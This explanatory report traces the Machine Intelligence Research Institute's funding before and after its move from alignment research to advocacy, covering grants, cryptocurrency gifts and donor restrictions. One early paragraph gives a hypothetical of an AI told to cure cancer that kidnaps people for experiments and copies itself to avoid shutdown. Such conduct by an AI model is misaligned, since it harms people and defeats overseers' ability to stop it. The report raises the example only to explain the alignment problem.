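# How MIRI was funded before and after its turn from research to advocacy

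## What MIRI is, how its work changed, and who paid for it before 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from causing human extinction. For about two decades it did this mainly through technical research. Since 2023 it has turned to advocacy, trying to persuade the public and policymakers that governments should halt the development of superintelligence. Gifts supplied most of MIRI's income in every year from 2010 to 2023, so its donors, many of whom had given to a research institute, had to consider whether to support advocacy.

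Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive sooner. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that such a system would not automatically share human values, and most of the institute's research moved to the problem of making it share them, which researchers now call alignment. Between 2006 and 2012 the institute also put a good deal of effort into building an audience, through the blog posts that led to the community site LessWrong and through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It took its present name in 2013.

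Nate Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, explained the alignment problem to donors with the example of a machine whose builders tell it to find a cure for cancer. The machine might work out that the most effective plan is to kidnap people for experiments and copy itself so that nobody can shut it down. A computer follows the program its makers wrote, which may differ from what they intended. MIRI's researchers, of whom there were three in 2015, looked for the mathematics that would let someone build a very capable reasoner and have grounds to trust it.

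### From alignment research to advocacy

By 2017 MIRI's leaders had come to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added a more engineering-heavy line of research to their mathematical work. Developers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers little by little to improve the output, so nobody designs what the finished system contains. MIRI's researchers hoped to find another practical way to build AI that would let people follow the system's thinking from the start. They kept most of this work private because they feared it would speed up AI development in general.

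In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was slow progress, which is worth little to people who think they are working to a deadline. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told supporters that it was scaling this research back and looking for other approaches. Some staff left, while others stayed to rescue the ideas or try new ones. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who answered questions beneath *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), still thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet", but conceded that essentially nothing had come of it.

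MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 regrouping. It continued some research on a smaller scale, and its senior people wrote at length, mostly for readers who already worked on AI risk, about why they thought the outlook was so poor.

The public campaign began in 2023, after ChatGPT's success set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk. Yudkowsky wrote an opinion piece for *TIME* and gave a TED talk. In December Malo Bourgon, who had been promoted from chief operating officer to chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on the risks of AI. MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024, ranking policy and communications above research. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, explained soon afterwards that MIRI had become steadily more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for long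 enough to find another way forward. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he preferred it because every other plan looked worse.

A MIRI staff member put a dissent on record with the announcement, arguing that research was the institute's comparative advantage in the longer run and that it should direct that research toward regulators and safety standards.

MIRI's spending changed more slowly than its strategy. In 2023, the year it began campaigning, MIRI increased its outreach spending from $0.19 million to $0.95 million, but it also increased its research spending from $3.58 million to $5.10 million (*Independent Auditors Report for 2023*, 2024). The gap narrowed in 2024, when MIRI spent $3.25 million on research and $1.76 million on outreach (*Independent Auditors Report for 2024*, 2025). Outreach overtook research only in 2025, when MIRI spent $3.80 million on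 outreach and $1.76 million on research (*Independent Auditors Report for 2025*). Advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,309 that year, when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

These figures are approximate, because MIRI's management divides salaries between the two headings by estimating how staff spend their time. They also understate the change, because "research" now covered different work. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, describes the institute's research as serving "AI governance goals". One publication it lists is about ways to verify international agreements on AI development. This is part of technical governance research, which studies how a rule or treaty on AI could work in practice. MIRI set up a team for it in 2024.

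A little alignment research continues. At the end of 2025 MIRI held $192,911 that donors had set aside for an "Eisenstat Research Program", apparently the work of the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. But MIRI no longer presents such work as its main business. In the 2024 version of the *Transparency and Financials* page on its website, MIRI still called it "imperative" to work toward a theory of reliable AI agents. The 2026 version keeps the general goal that smarter-than-human AI should have a positive impact, but omits the sentence about a theory.

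The purposes listed on MIRI's tax return include doing research, raising awareness and advising researchers and leaders, which is broad enough to cover both its research and its campaigning. How much money MIRI could move between the two therefore depended on the conditions individual donors had set.

### The terms on which donors give

A charity's reserves are the money it has in the bank, and its runway is how long those reserves would last at the expected rate of spending. For example, a charity with $3 million in reserves that expects to spend $1 million a year has a runway of three years.

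Suppose that $2 million of the reserves came as general support, which the charity may spend on any of its charitable work. Another donor gave $600,000 on condition that the charity not spend it until next year. This is a time restriction, and once the date passes, the charity can spend the money like general support, provided the donor attached no other condition. The last $400,000 was given only for a mathematics workshop, which is a purpose restriction. If the charity now gives up mathematics for campaigning, it can spend the $2 million on campaigning immediately and the $600,000 from next year, but the $400,000 remains restricted to the workshop.

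The size of a matching grant, by contrast, depends on how much other people give. If a wealthy supporter offers to match gifts up to $250,000 and other donors give $150,000, the supporter pays $150,000 and keeps the remaining $100,000.

MIRI has held both kinds of restricted money. At the end of 2023, a few days before it announced its new strategy, it had net assets of $19.66 million. Time restrictions covered $8.59 million of that, and purpose restrictions covered about $422,000, nearly all of it for AI Impacts, a research project whose funds MIRI holds. Donors had tied only about two per cent of the money to particular work. MIRI could spend the rest on advocacy, some of it immediately and some once the time restrictions ended, as they all had by the end of 2025. Auditors record only the conditions that donors set, and a donor who set none may still have expected the money to pay for research.

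### The tax returns and the list of contributors

US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authority. The table's figures for 2010 to 2024 come from MIRI's returns, as published on the news organisation ProPublica's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2025 figures come from the audited accounts. Unlike the returns, these include changes in the value of investments MIRI still holds, so revenue for 2025 is not strictly comparable with earlier years.

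| Year | Revenue ($m) | Expenses ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
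| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |
| 2025 (audited accounts) | 4.58 | 7.66 | 12.37 |

MIRI's net assets, what it owns less what it owes, are close to its reserves. At the end of 2015 they would have covered about sixteen months of spending at that year's rate. At the end of 2021, after very large gifts of cryptocurrency, they would have covered more than four years. Every year since then, MIRI has spent more than it took in, so throughout the advocacy period up to 2025 it drew on savings built up beforehand.

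The returns give totals but not donors' names, which US charities need not disclose to the public. The main evidence for names is *Top Contributors*, a list on MIRI's website last updated on 30 April 2026. MIRI counts 4,872 contributors in its history. The list names fewer than 200 of them, those who gave $5,000 or more and wanted to appear, and shows how much each gave.

Each of those sums is an undated running total of everything the donor has given MIRI. A donor counts as "recent" if they gave at least $500 in the past five years, so someone who gave $100,000 in 2012 and $500 in 2023 would appear as a recent contributor of $100,500. The totals also include what MIRI calls "matching funds leveraged". A supporter whose $1,000 drew another $1,000 from a matching grant may therefore be listed at $2,000, and adding up the column risks counting some of the money twice.

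More seriously, the contributor list omits anonymous donors, some of whom gave a great deal. The 2026 version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* separately describes twelve donors who each gave at least $500,000, without stating the amounts. Three of them are unnamed cryptocurrency investors. The donors seem to be ordered by how much they gave, starting with the largest. If so, the largest single source of money in MIRI's history is a person who is not on the contributor list.

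### Donors before 2016

For the early years the list is probably a better guide, since most of the large anonymous gifts came later. The largest donor listed from that period is the Thiel Foundation, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's private foundation, which gave $1,627,000 in all. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says Thiel began donating sometime between 2004 and 2009, when Tyler Emerson was executive director and the Singularity Summit began. It is hard to establish how much of the budget the foundation supplied in any one year, but according to its tax returns, MIRI received about $6.6 million in contributions from 2010 to 2015. Even if all of the foundation's money had come in those six years, it would have made up about a quarter of the total, and some of it very likely came earlier.

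Besides donations, MIRI reported income of between $159,000 and $295,000 a year from its own programmes from 2010 to 2012. That figure fell to $1,203 in 2013. The earlier income probably came from ticket sales for the Singularity Summit, which MIRI sold to Singularity University after the 2012 event. MIRI then depended much more heavily on donors, and contributions made up over 95 per cent of its revenue in 2015.

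Many of these donors were individuals, some with close ties to the institute. The list credits Edwin Evans, who chaired the board for years, with $639,196, and Soares and several other employees with smaller sums. It does not show how much of this money they gave before 2016.

MIRI's summer fundraiser in 2015 raised $631,957 from 263 donors, roughly two-fifths of the year's contributions and the most MIRI had ever raised in one drive. The average gift was about $2,400, though a few large gifts probably account for much of the total. There was no matching grant, because the large donors who would normally have provided matching funds gave directly.

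Soares had set out in advance what MIRI would do with different sums. With $250,000, it could keep a twelve-month runway and hire one to three researchers in addition to the three it had and the two about to start. With $500,000, it could grow to ten researchers. At $1.5 million it would recruit top mathematicians from around the world, at $3 million it would begin to lengthen its runway, and at $6 million it would build a second research team to take a different approach to alignment. The drive raised more than $500,000 but fell well short of $1.5 million.

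These plans had almost nothing to do with the general public and nothing to do with governments. The closest thing to outreach was an idea for conferences and programming tournaments to interest more people in the technical problems. Donors in 2015 were paying for researchers, as Soares explained to them in some detail.

Institutions were also starting to fund MIRI. Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI safety. A programme of research grants followed, with $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. MIRI researchers shared in four of the grants and led the work on two. A year later Open Philanthropy began to support MIRI directly, with a general support grant of $500,000, about four-fifths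 of what 263 donors had given the summer before. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that it had made the grant "despite strong reservations" about the research.

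## Open Philanthropy's grants, 2016 to 2020

Three larger grants followed the first. In all, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave MIRI $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020, far more than any other institution did. The money came mainly from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. MIRI lists Open Philanthropy second among its largest contributors, after an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research, and it published less of its reasoning as the grants grew.

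### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI's research one paper at a time. MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months that it thought particularly noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much another recruit would contribute. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing power to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

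Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

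Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisers also generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to making advanced AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if somebody built transformative AI within twenty years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. That doubt looks stronger in hindsight, because deep learning produced the systems that MIRI now campaigns about.

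MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not the research had made progress, because it thought they would need much more discussion with its researchers than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about its progress. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to assess progress, and called its own view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative.

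### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff thought they could justify any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million, and chose the one they felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". That amount was about a quarter of MIRI's budget, and similar to what they expected to give the stronger academic groups in the field.

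Open Philanthropy had made few grants on AI risk by then, so the signal sent by a grant mattered. It explained the following year that a large grant might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it meant to give.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, when very few people paid attention to it, and the advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI's senior staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it owed them something in return.

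Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI because it expected the grant to bring more people into safety research without drawing many away from the leading AI laboratories. It wanted some researchers to concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong, a task that suited MIRI's pessimism. It also acknowledged that it might have misjudged MIRI's research, since few people were qualified to assess it. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

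Open Philanthropy also had a reservation about how MIRI communicated in public. It believed that MIRI often did so in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or reluctant to work on it, and that MIRI might do more harm of this kind in future. This was a minor concern in 2016, but it bears directly on whether the case for the grants also applies to advocacy.

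The grant was for general support, so it did not commit MIRI to research. But MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the money was for studying the questions in its two research agendas, one on the mathematical foundations of reasoning and the other on machine learning. Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but that it was unlikely to keep renewing it two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

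### The logical induction review

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in October 2017, earlier than it had planned, with $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a single review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a way for a computer to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi can still give each digit a one-in-ten chance, and the paper describes how to form and improve such estimates across mathematics.

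Logical induction was one of the five results from 2016, but MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person. The outside reviewers had therefore not seen the result that MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

The new reviewer, a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was very positive about the paper. Open Philanthropy said that this person was interested in AI safety, and that at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning field generally considered them outstanding. It had found nobody else with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research.

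The new grant was seven and a half times the size of the last, and one enthusiastic reader was a narrow basis for it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not generally give another laboratory this much based on such a review alone, and that most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. But it now had firmer grounds for thinking that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That chance could justify a grant even if the research would probably fail, provided that success would be valuable enough.

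By then Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants on AI risk, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, and MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries for researchers, engineers and support staff. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, which was 59% of MIRI's spending in 2017 but only 34% in 2018, because MIRI grew so quickly.

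Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $150,000 in June 2018, this time specifically for an AI safety retraining program. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, MIRI planned to offer stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety.

### Grants by averaged votes

In 2019 Open Philanthropy began using a committee to set the size of its grants to MIRI, a method it described in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and Open Philanthropy counted MIRI as part of it. The committee's members, who were Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers, read material from each organisation, discussed it, and voted individually on how to divide a set budget, with the option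 of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

With this method, a few enthusiasts can have a large effect. If four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give it $6 million, the average is $2 million, twice what most of the committee wanted. The size of a grant is therefore a poor guide to what the typical member thought of the recipient. Open Philanthropy preferred averages to majority or consensus decisions because it wanted to leave room for individual judgment. This fits its "hits-based" approach of accepting many failures for the sake of an occasional great success.

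Open Philanthropy acknowledged the doubts behind this experiment. It had found it hard to decide how much to give these organisations, and felt it was not overseeing them closely enough given how much of their funding it provided. It also thought that individual donors sometimes believed it had investigated the organisations more deeply than it had, so donors who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did may have relied on less scrutiny than they supposed.

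The committee's first grant to MIRI, awarded in February 2019, was $2,112,500 over two years. It was in addition to the 2017 grant, which still had a payment left. MIRI (2019) calculated that Open Philanthropy's support would rise from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. In November, Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to the February grant, bringing it to $2,652,500.

In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's plans for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. On the merits, it wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. In 2020 it awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years, nearly three times the 2019 amount and the largest of the four grants. It published the least explanation for this grant, repeating its 2019 comment on the merits almost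 word for word.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to do a more thorough reassessment after two years. It did not describe a new review of MIRI's research with either the 2019 or the 2020 grant. By then MIRI was keeping most of its newer work private, which would have made such a review harder.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism managed, gave MIRI $100,000 in April 2020. Helen Toner, who explained the decision in the fund's *April 2020* (2020), found MIRI challenging to evaluate too, because much of its public work did not fit within an existing discipline, the case for that work depended on guesses about how AI would develop, and the rest of its work was private.

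Toner relied instead on the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires and *The Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of a MIRI paper on decision theory, the study of rational choice. These are reasonable signs that MIRI employed able people, but weak evidence about whether its private research was working. Eight months later, MIRI told supporters it was scaling that research back.

### What the 2020 grant paid for

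The 2020 award of $7.70 million was the largest grant MIRI had ever received. Open Philanthropy also had about $1.06 million left to pay from its 2019 grant, half of that grant's value before the November addition. The two sums came to about $8.76 million for 2020 and 2021, or $4.38 million a year. MIRI put that at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets, which implies expected spending of about $7.3 million a year.

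MIRI's forecast was accurate, as it spent an average of $7.27 million a year over the two years. Open Philanthropy had supplied about a quarter of MIRI's budget in 2016 and now supplied well over half, although it had not reported a higher opinion of the research since 2017.

For a time, some of this money was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. MIRI announced that about $6.24 million of the grant came from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million, just under a fifth, from a partnership with Delo. Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, had introduced the partnership in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019). Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year, and Open Philanthropy would choose which projects to support with it, including work on AI risk.

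Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership after Delo faced legal charges. MIRI added a note to its announcement saying that the grant was still the same size and that "other funders" had provided the money. Karnofsky wrote in an update to the original post that Open Philanthropy had never received anything from Delo, and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all the grants Delo was going to help fund. Good Ventures still lists the 2020 grant at $6,243,750, which is $1.46 million too low.

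None of Delo's money reached MIRI, but the episode shows that institutional and cryptocurrency funding can overlap. Had the partnership gone ahead, Delo's $1.46 million would have come to MIRI as part of an Open Philanthropy grant, in an amount that Open Philanthropy's committee had set. A list of MIRI's donors might then have named only Open Philanthropy as the source.

### The missing $1.3 million

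The four general support grants total $14,606,250. MIRI's contributor list of April 2026 shows $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy, about $1.32 million more. The retraining grant accounts for $150,000 of the difference. Nearly all the rest matches grants to AI Impacts, whose funds MIRI holds.

The project studies questions about the future of AI. AI Impacts asked supporters to make their cheques payable to MIRI and write "For AI Impacts" on them. Open Philanthropy gave the project general support five times:

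- $32,000 in 2016, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017)
- $100,000 in 2018, which Open Philanthropy explicitly sent through MIRI
- $50,000 in 2020, also through MIRI, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*
- $364,893 in 2022, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support*
- $620,000 over two years in 2023, the last and largest that Open Philanthropy made.

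Adding these to the grants for MIRI's own work leaves only $2,000 unexplained.

| Grants from Open Philanthropy | Awarded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, general support | August 2016 | $500,000 |
| MIRI, general support over three years | October 2017 | $3,750,000 |
| MIRI, AI safety retraining | June 2018 | $150,000 |
| MIRI, general support over two years | February 2019 | $2,652,500 |
| MIRI, general support over two years | February 2020 | $7,703,750 |
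| AI Impacts, five general support grants | 2016 to 2023 | $1,166,893 |
| **Total** | | **$15,923,143** |
| Total on MIRI's contributor list | April 2026 | $15,925,143 |

An older version of the list supports this explanation. In November 2021 MIRI credited Open Philanthropy with $14,758,050, which is $1,800 more than the total of the five grants for MIRI's own work, so it had evidently not yet counted any money for AI Impacts. By April 2026 the figure had risen by $1,167,093, only $200 more than the total of the AI Impacts grants in the table.

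The match depends on leaving out one more AI Impacts grant, for a survey of AI experts, which Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists as $345,000. The survey grant was originally $150,000, according to AI Impacts (2023). That original amount happens to equal the sum of the 2018 and 2020 grants to AI Impacts, so MIRI might have counted the survey grant and omitted those two. Either way, the extra money was for AI Impacts, not for MIRI's own work.

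MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) imply that about $560,000 left the AI Impacts fund in 2024. MIRI probably counted most of that as research. If so, up to a sixth of the $3.25 million it reported for research that year went to AI Impacts, a project with its own donors and agenda.

### The last grant and the turn to advocacy

Open Philanthropy appears to have made no grant for MIRI's own work after February 2020. The entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, cites the grants database for a total of just over $14.7 million as of July 2022. The five grants to MIRI in the table add up to $14.76 million, so Open Philanthropy had made no further grants by then. In 2025 it still listed the 2020 award as the newest of MIRI's other grants. MIRI's own total for April 2026 leaves almost no room for another one.

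Open Philanthropy's new money after 2021 was for AI Impacts. It included $310,000 that MIRI recorded in 2024, half of a two-year grant made in 2023. MIRI still lists Open Philanthropy among its recent contributors, with the whole $15.9 million beside its name, and readers could easily mistake this for major support of MIRI's advocacy.

Little of Open Philanthropy's grant money can have paid for advocacy directly. MIRI spent $14.5 million in 2020 and 2021, more than the $8.76 million it expected from Open Philanthropy for those years, so it had probably used up the grants before the campaign began. The grants may still have helped indirectly. Because they covered 60% of MIRI's spending, MIRI could save more of its other donations, and it was free to spend most of those savings on advocacy later.

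Open Philanthropy's two-year award to MIRI covered 2020 and 2021, and no renewal followed in 2022. MIRI's advocacy cannot have been the reason, because its public campaign did not begin until 2023, though advocacy may have played a part in the later, disputed narrowing of Good Ventures' giving. MIRI had less need of a renewal, since it ended 2021 with $29.6 million. It announced its new strategy in January 2024, almost four years after Open Philanthropy's last grant for its work.

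## The cryptocurrency gifts and the years without a fundraiser

After Open Philanthropy's grants ran out, MIRI relied mainly on savings. Most of these savings came from two cryptocurrency gifts in May 2021, together worth almost $20 million. MIRI described the gifts at the time as contributions to its research programme. The donor of the larger gift limited how much of it MIRI could spend each year, so more than half of that gift became available only in 2024 and 2025, after MIRI had announced its turn to advocacy.

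### The boom of 2017

MIRI had received one windfall of this kind before. In 2013 Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple, gave it about $500,000 in the network's currency, XRP, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. That was a third of MIRI's contributions for the year.

Much more came in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices soared. On 30 May an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a network whose currency is ether (ETH), unexpectedly gave MIRI $1.01 million, according to MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). MIRI called it its largest donation to date in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The gift equalled almost half of MIRI's spending for the year. The investor apparently lived outside the United States, because the gift accounts for most of a jump in the share of MIRI's support from abroad.

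MIRI then held its usual December fundraiser, telling donors that it wanted to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). It set three targets, the highest being $1.25 million. It raised twice that, $2,504,625 from 358 donors, with 66% of the money in cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). The largest gift was $763,970 in ether from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Three professional poker players, who had offered to match other people's donations, gave $300,000.

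Over the whole year MIRI raised about $5.85 million, roughly 42% of it in cryptocurrency. Nearly all of the cryptocurrency came from the four largest gifts listed in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), which were from the anonymous investor, Buterin, the poker players, and a donor named Christian Calderon. Without the cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million, 50% more than in 2016, partly because Open Philanthropy had increased its support.

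Cryptocurrency prices had fallen a long way by the next fundraiser. It raised $951,817, only about 6% of it from cryptocurrency holders, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). Without cryptocurrency gifts, the two drives raised almost the same amount, about $850,000 in 2017 and $895,000 in 2018, so the fall of more than $1.5 million came entirely from cryptocurrency.

The 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, and no single gift exceeded $100,000. In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, Colm Ó Riain, who ran MIRI's fundraising, listed several possible reasons for the shortfall. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better ether price. Others disliked its policy of keeping most research private, or felt unable to judge work they could not read. Ó Riain also wrote that a fundraiser's success tended to depend on one to four large donors, many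 of whom gave only once or at irregular intervals.

MIRI left large surprise gifts out of its 2017 targets because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls".

### The two gifts of May 2021

The next windfall was much larger. A donor whom MIRI identified as the Ethereum investor of 2017 gave it 3,001 MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each. MKR is the governance token of MakerDAO, a project on the Ethereum network, and its holders can vote on how to run the project. MakerDAO issues a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady value, but MKR's own price can rise or fall steeply.

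Buterin's gift of 1,050 ETH, worth $4,378,159, arrived the day before MIRI announced both donations in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The two gifts made up more than three quarters of MIRI's contributions in 2021 and would have paid for almost three years at that year's rate of spending.

MIRI sold the MKR straight away, exchanging an asset of uncertain value for a known number of dollars. That certainty was important because the gift had to last until 2025. If MIRI had kept the tokens and their price had halved, it would have lost $7.8 million, more than a year's spending. It gave up the chance of a further rise, but the cryptocurrency market crashed the following year.

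MIRI seems to have lost some money on the tokens even though it sold them quickly. It records donated cryptocurrency at the market price on the day it arrives. At the end of 2024 MIRI still held $6,085,297 under a time restriction, which is $492,468 more than the $5,592,829 of the gift that should have remained by the announced schedule. That difference is close to the $495,133 loss on the sale of assets that MIRI reported in 2021, according to the tax data on ProPublica. MIRI therefore probably valued the tokens at about $16.09 million when they arrived, and lost 3% of that before it finished selling them.

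MIRI must also have sold Buterin's ether by the end of 2021. MIRI's *Independent Auditor’s Report for 2023* (2024) shows that it held only $126,637 in cryptocurrency at the end of 2022, after selling less than $7,000 worth that year.

MIRI had not always sold donated cryptocurrency so quickly. CoinDesk reported that it would not convert McCaleb's XRP into dollars straight away. MIRI also kept a small holding of lumens, the currency of Stellar, another network that McCaleb developed. In 2025 that holding lost about two fifths of its value, or roughly $131,000. The same percentage fall in the MKR would have cost MIRI more than $6 million.

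### A limit on timing

The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024. This allowance could cover between a third and just under half of MIRI's spending in those years. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

| Year | Newly available from the gift ($m) | MIRI's total spending ($m) | Gift as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
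| 2021 | 2.50 | 6.81 | 37% |
| 2022 | 2.50 | 5.33 | 47% |
| 2023 | 2.50 | 6.88 | 36% |
| 2024 | 2.50 | 6.51 | 38% |
| 2025 | 5.59 | 7.66 | 73% |
| **Total** | **15.59** | **33.19** | **47%** |

$5 million of the gift became available before the public campaign began in 2023, and the other $10.6 million followed over the next three years. The donor had announced no restrictions on its use, so MIRI could spend it on communications and governance as well as mathematics.

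MIRI can be roughly estimated to have spent about $3.8 million of the gift on outreach by the end of 2025, and a further amount on technical governance research. Nobody can trace particular dollars through MIRI's accounts, so the estimate assumes that it spent each instalment in the year it became available, and divided it between activities in the same proportions as the rest of its budget. The estimate may be too high for 2025, since MIRI had enough other money that year to save part of the last instalment.

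The yearly limit probably never stopped MIRI from doing anything it wanted. At the end of 2023, MIRI had $10.65 million in unrestricted funds, enough for about a year and a half of spending, in addition to the restricted money. The limit did require MIRI to keep more than a third of the gift until 2025, the year its book came out. The donor could hardly have foreseen this in 2021, but the schedule suited the advocacy well.

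### What the donors wanted

MIRI said in its newsletter that the restricted gift was "like a multi-year grant". The gift did affect MIRI's budget that way, but a funder who pays a grant in stages can usually reconsider before the next payment or decline to renew. The anonymous donor gave the full amount in 2021, so had no later payment to withhold when MIRI changed its strategy.

MIRI has published the size of the gift and the timing rule, but almost nothing else about the donor's intentions. It has not said why the donor wanted the money spread over five years, whether the donor expected it to pay for research, whether anyone at MIRI consulted the donor before the turn to advocacy, or whether the donor approved of the change.

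The $15.6 million gift came five months after MIRI admitted that its main research project had largely failed, and the money was not tied to a project. The donor was probably backing MIRI's people and their judgment. If so, the donor left MIRI free to change course, and MIRI did so.

But the changes of course that MIRI had described in December 2020 would all have kept it doing alignment research. MIRI said it might house several approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the failed project into later work. A donor who read that update would have expected MIRI to look for better research, and had no reason to expect a campaign to halt AI development. MIRI also wrote that Buterin had given to "our research program", though Buterin may have described his gift differently.

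MIRI had hinted at wider plans once before, in 2017, when it told donors that if its funding grew far beyond what it needed for hiring, it would probably start new initiatives to address the risk from AI "from other angles". This shows that MIRI had thought about spending a windfall outside its existing programmes, but it is weak evidence of what a donor understood four years later.

MIRI announced no conditions on Buterin's gift, so that money too could pay for advocacy. Buterin did later object to advocacy by another charity, the Future of Life Institute.

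### Six years without a fundraiser

MIRI held no formal fundraiser between December 2019 and December 2025. The initial reasons predated the large cryptocurrency gifts. By December 2020, MIRI had already received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn makes much of his giving, and about $1.1 million from others. Its research was also in transition, and it preferred to make its case to donors once its plans were "more solid".

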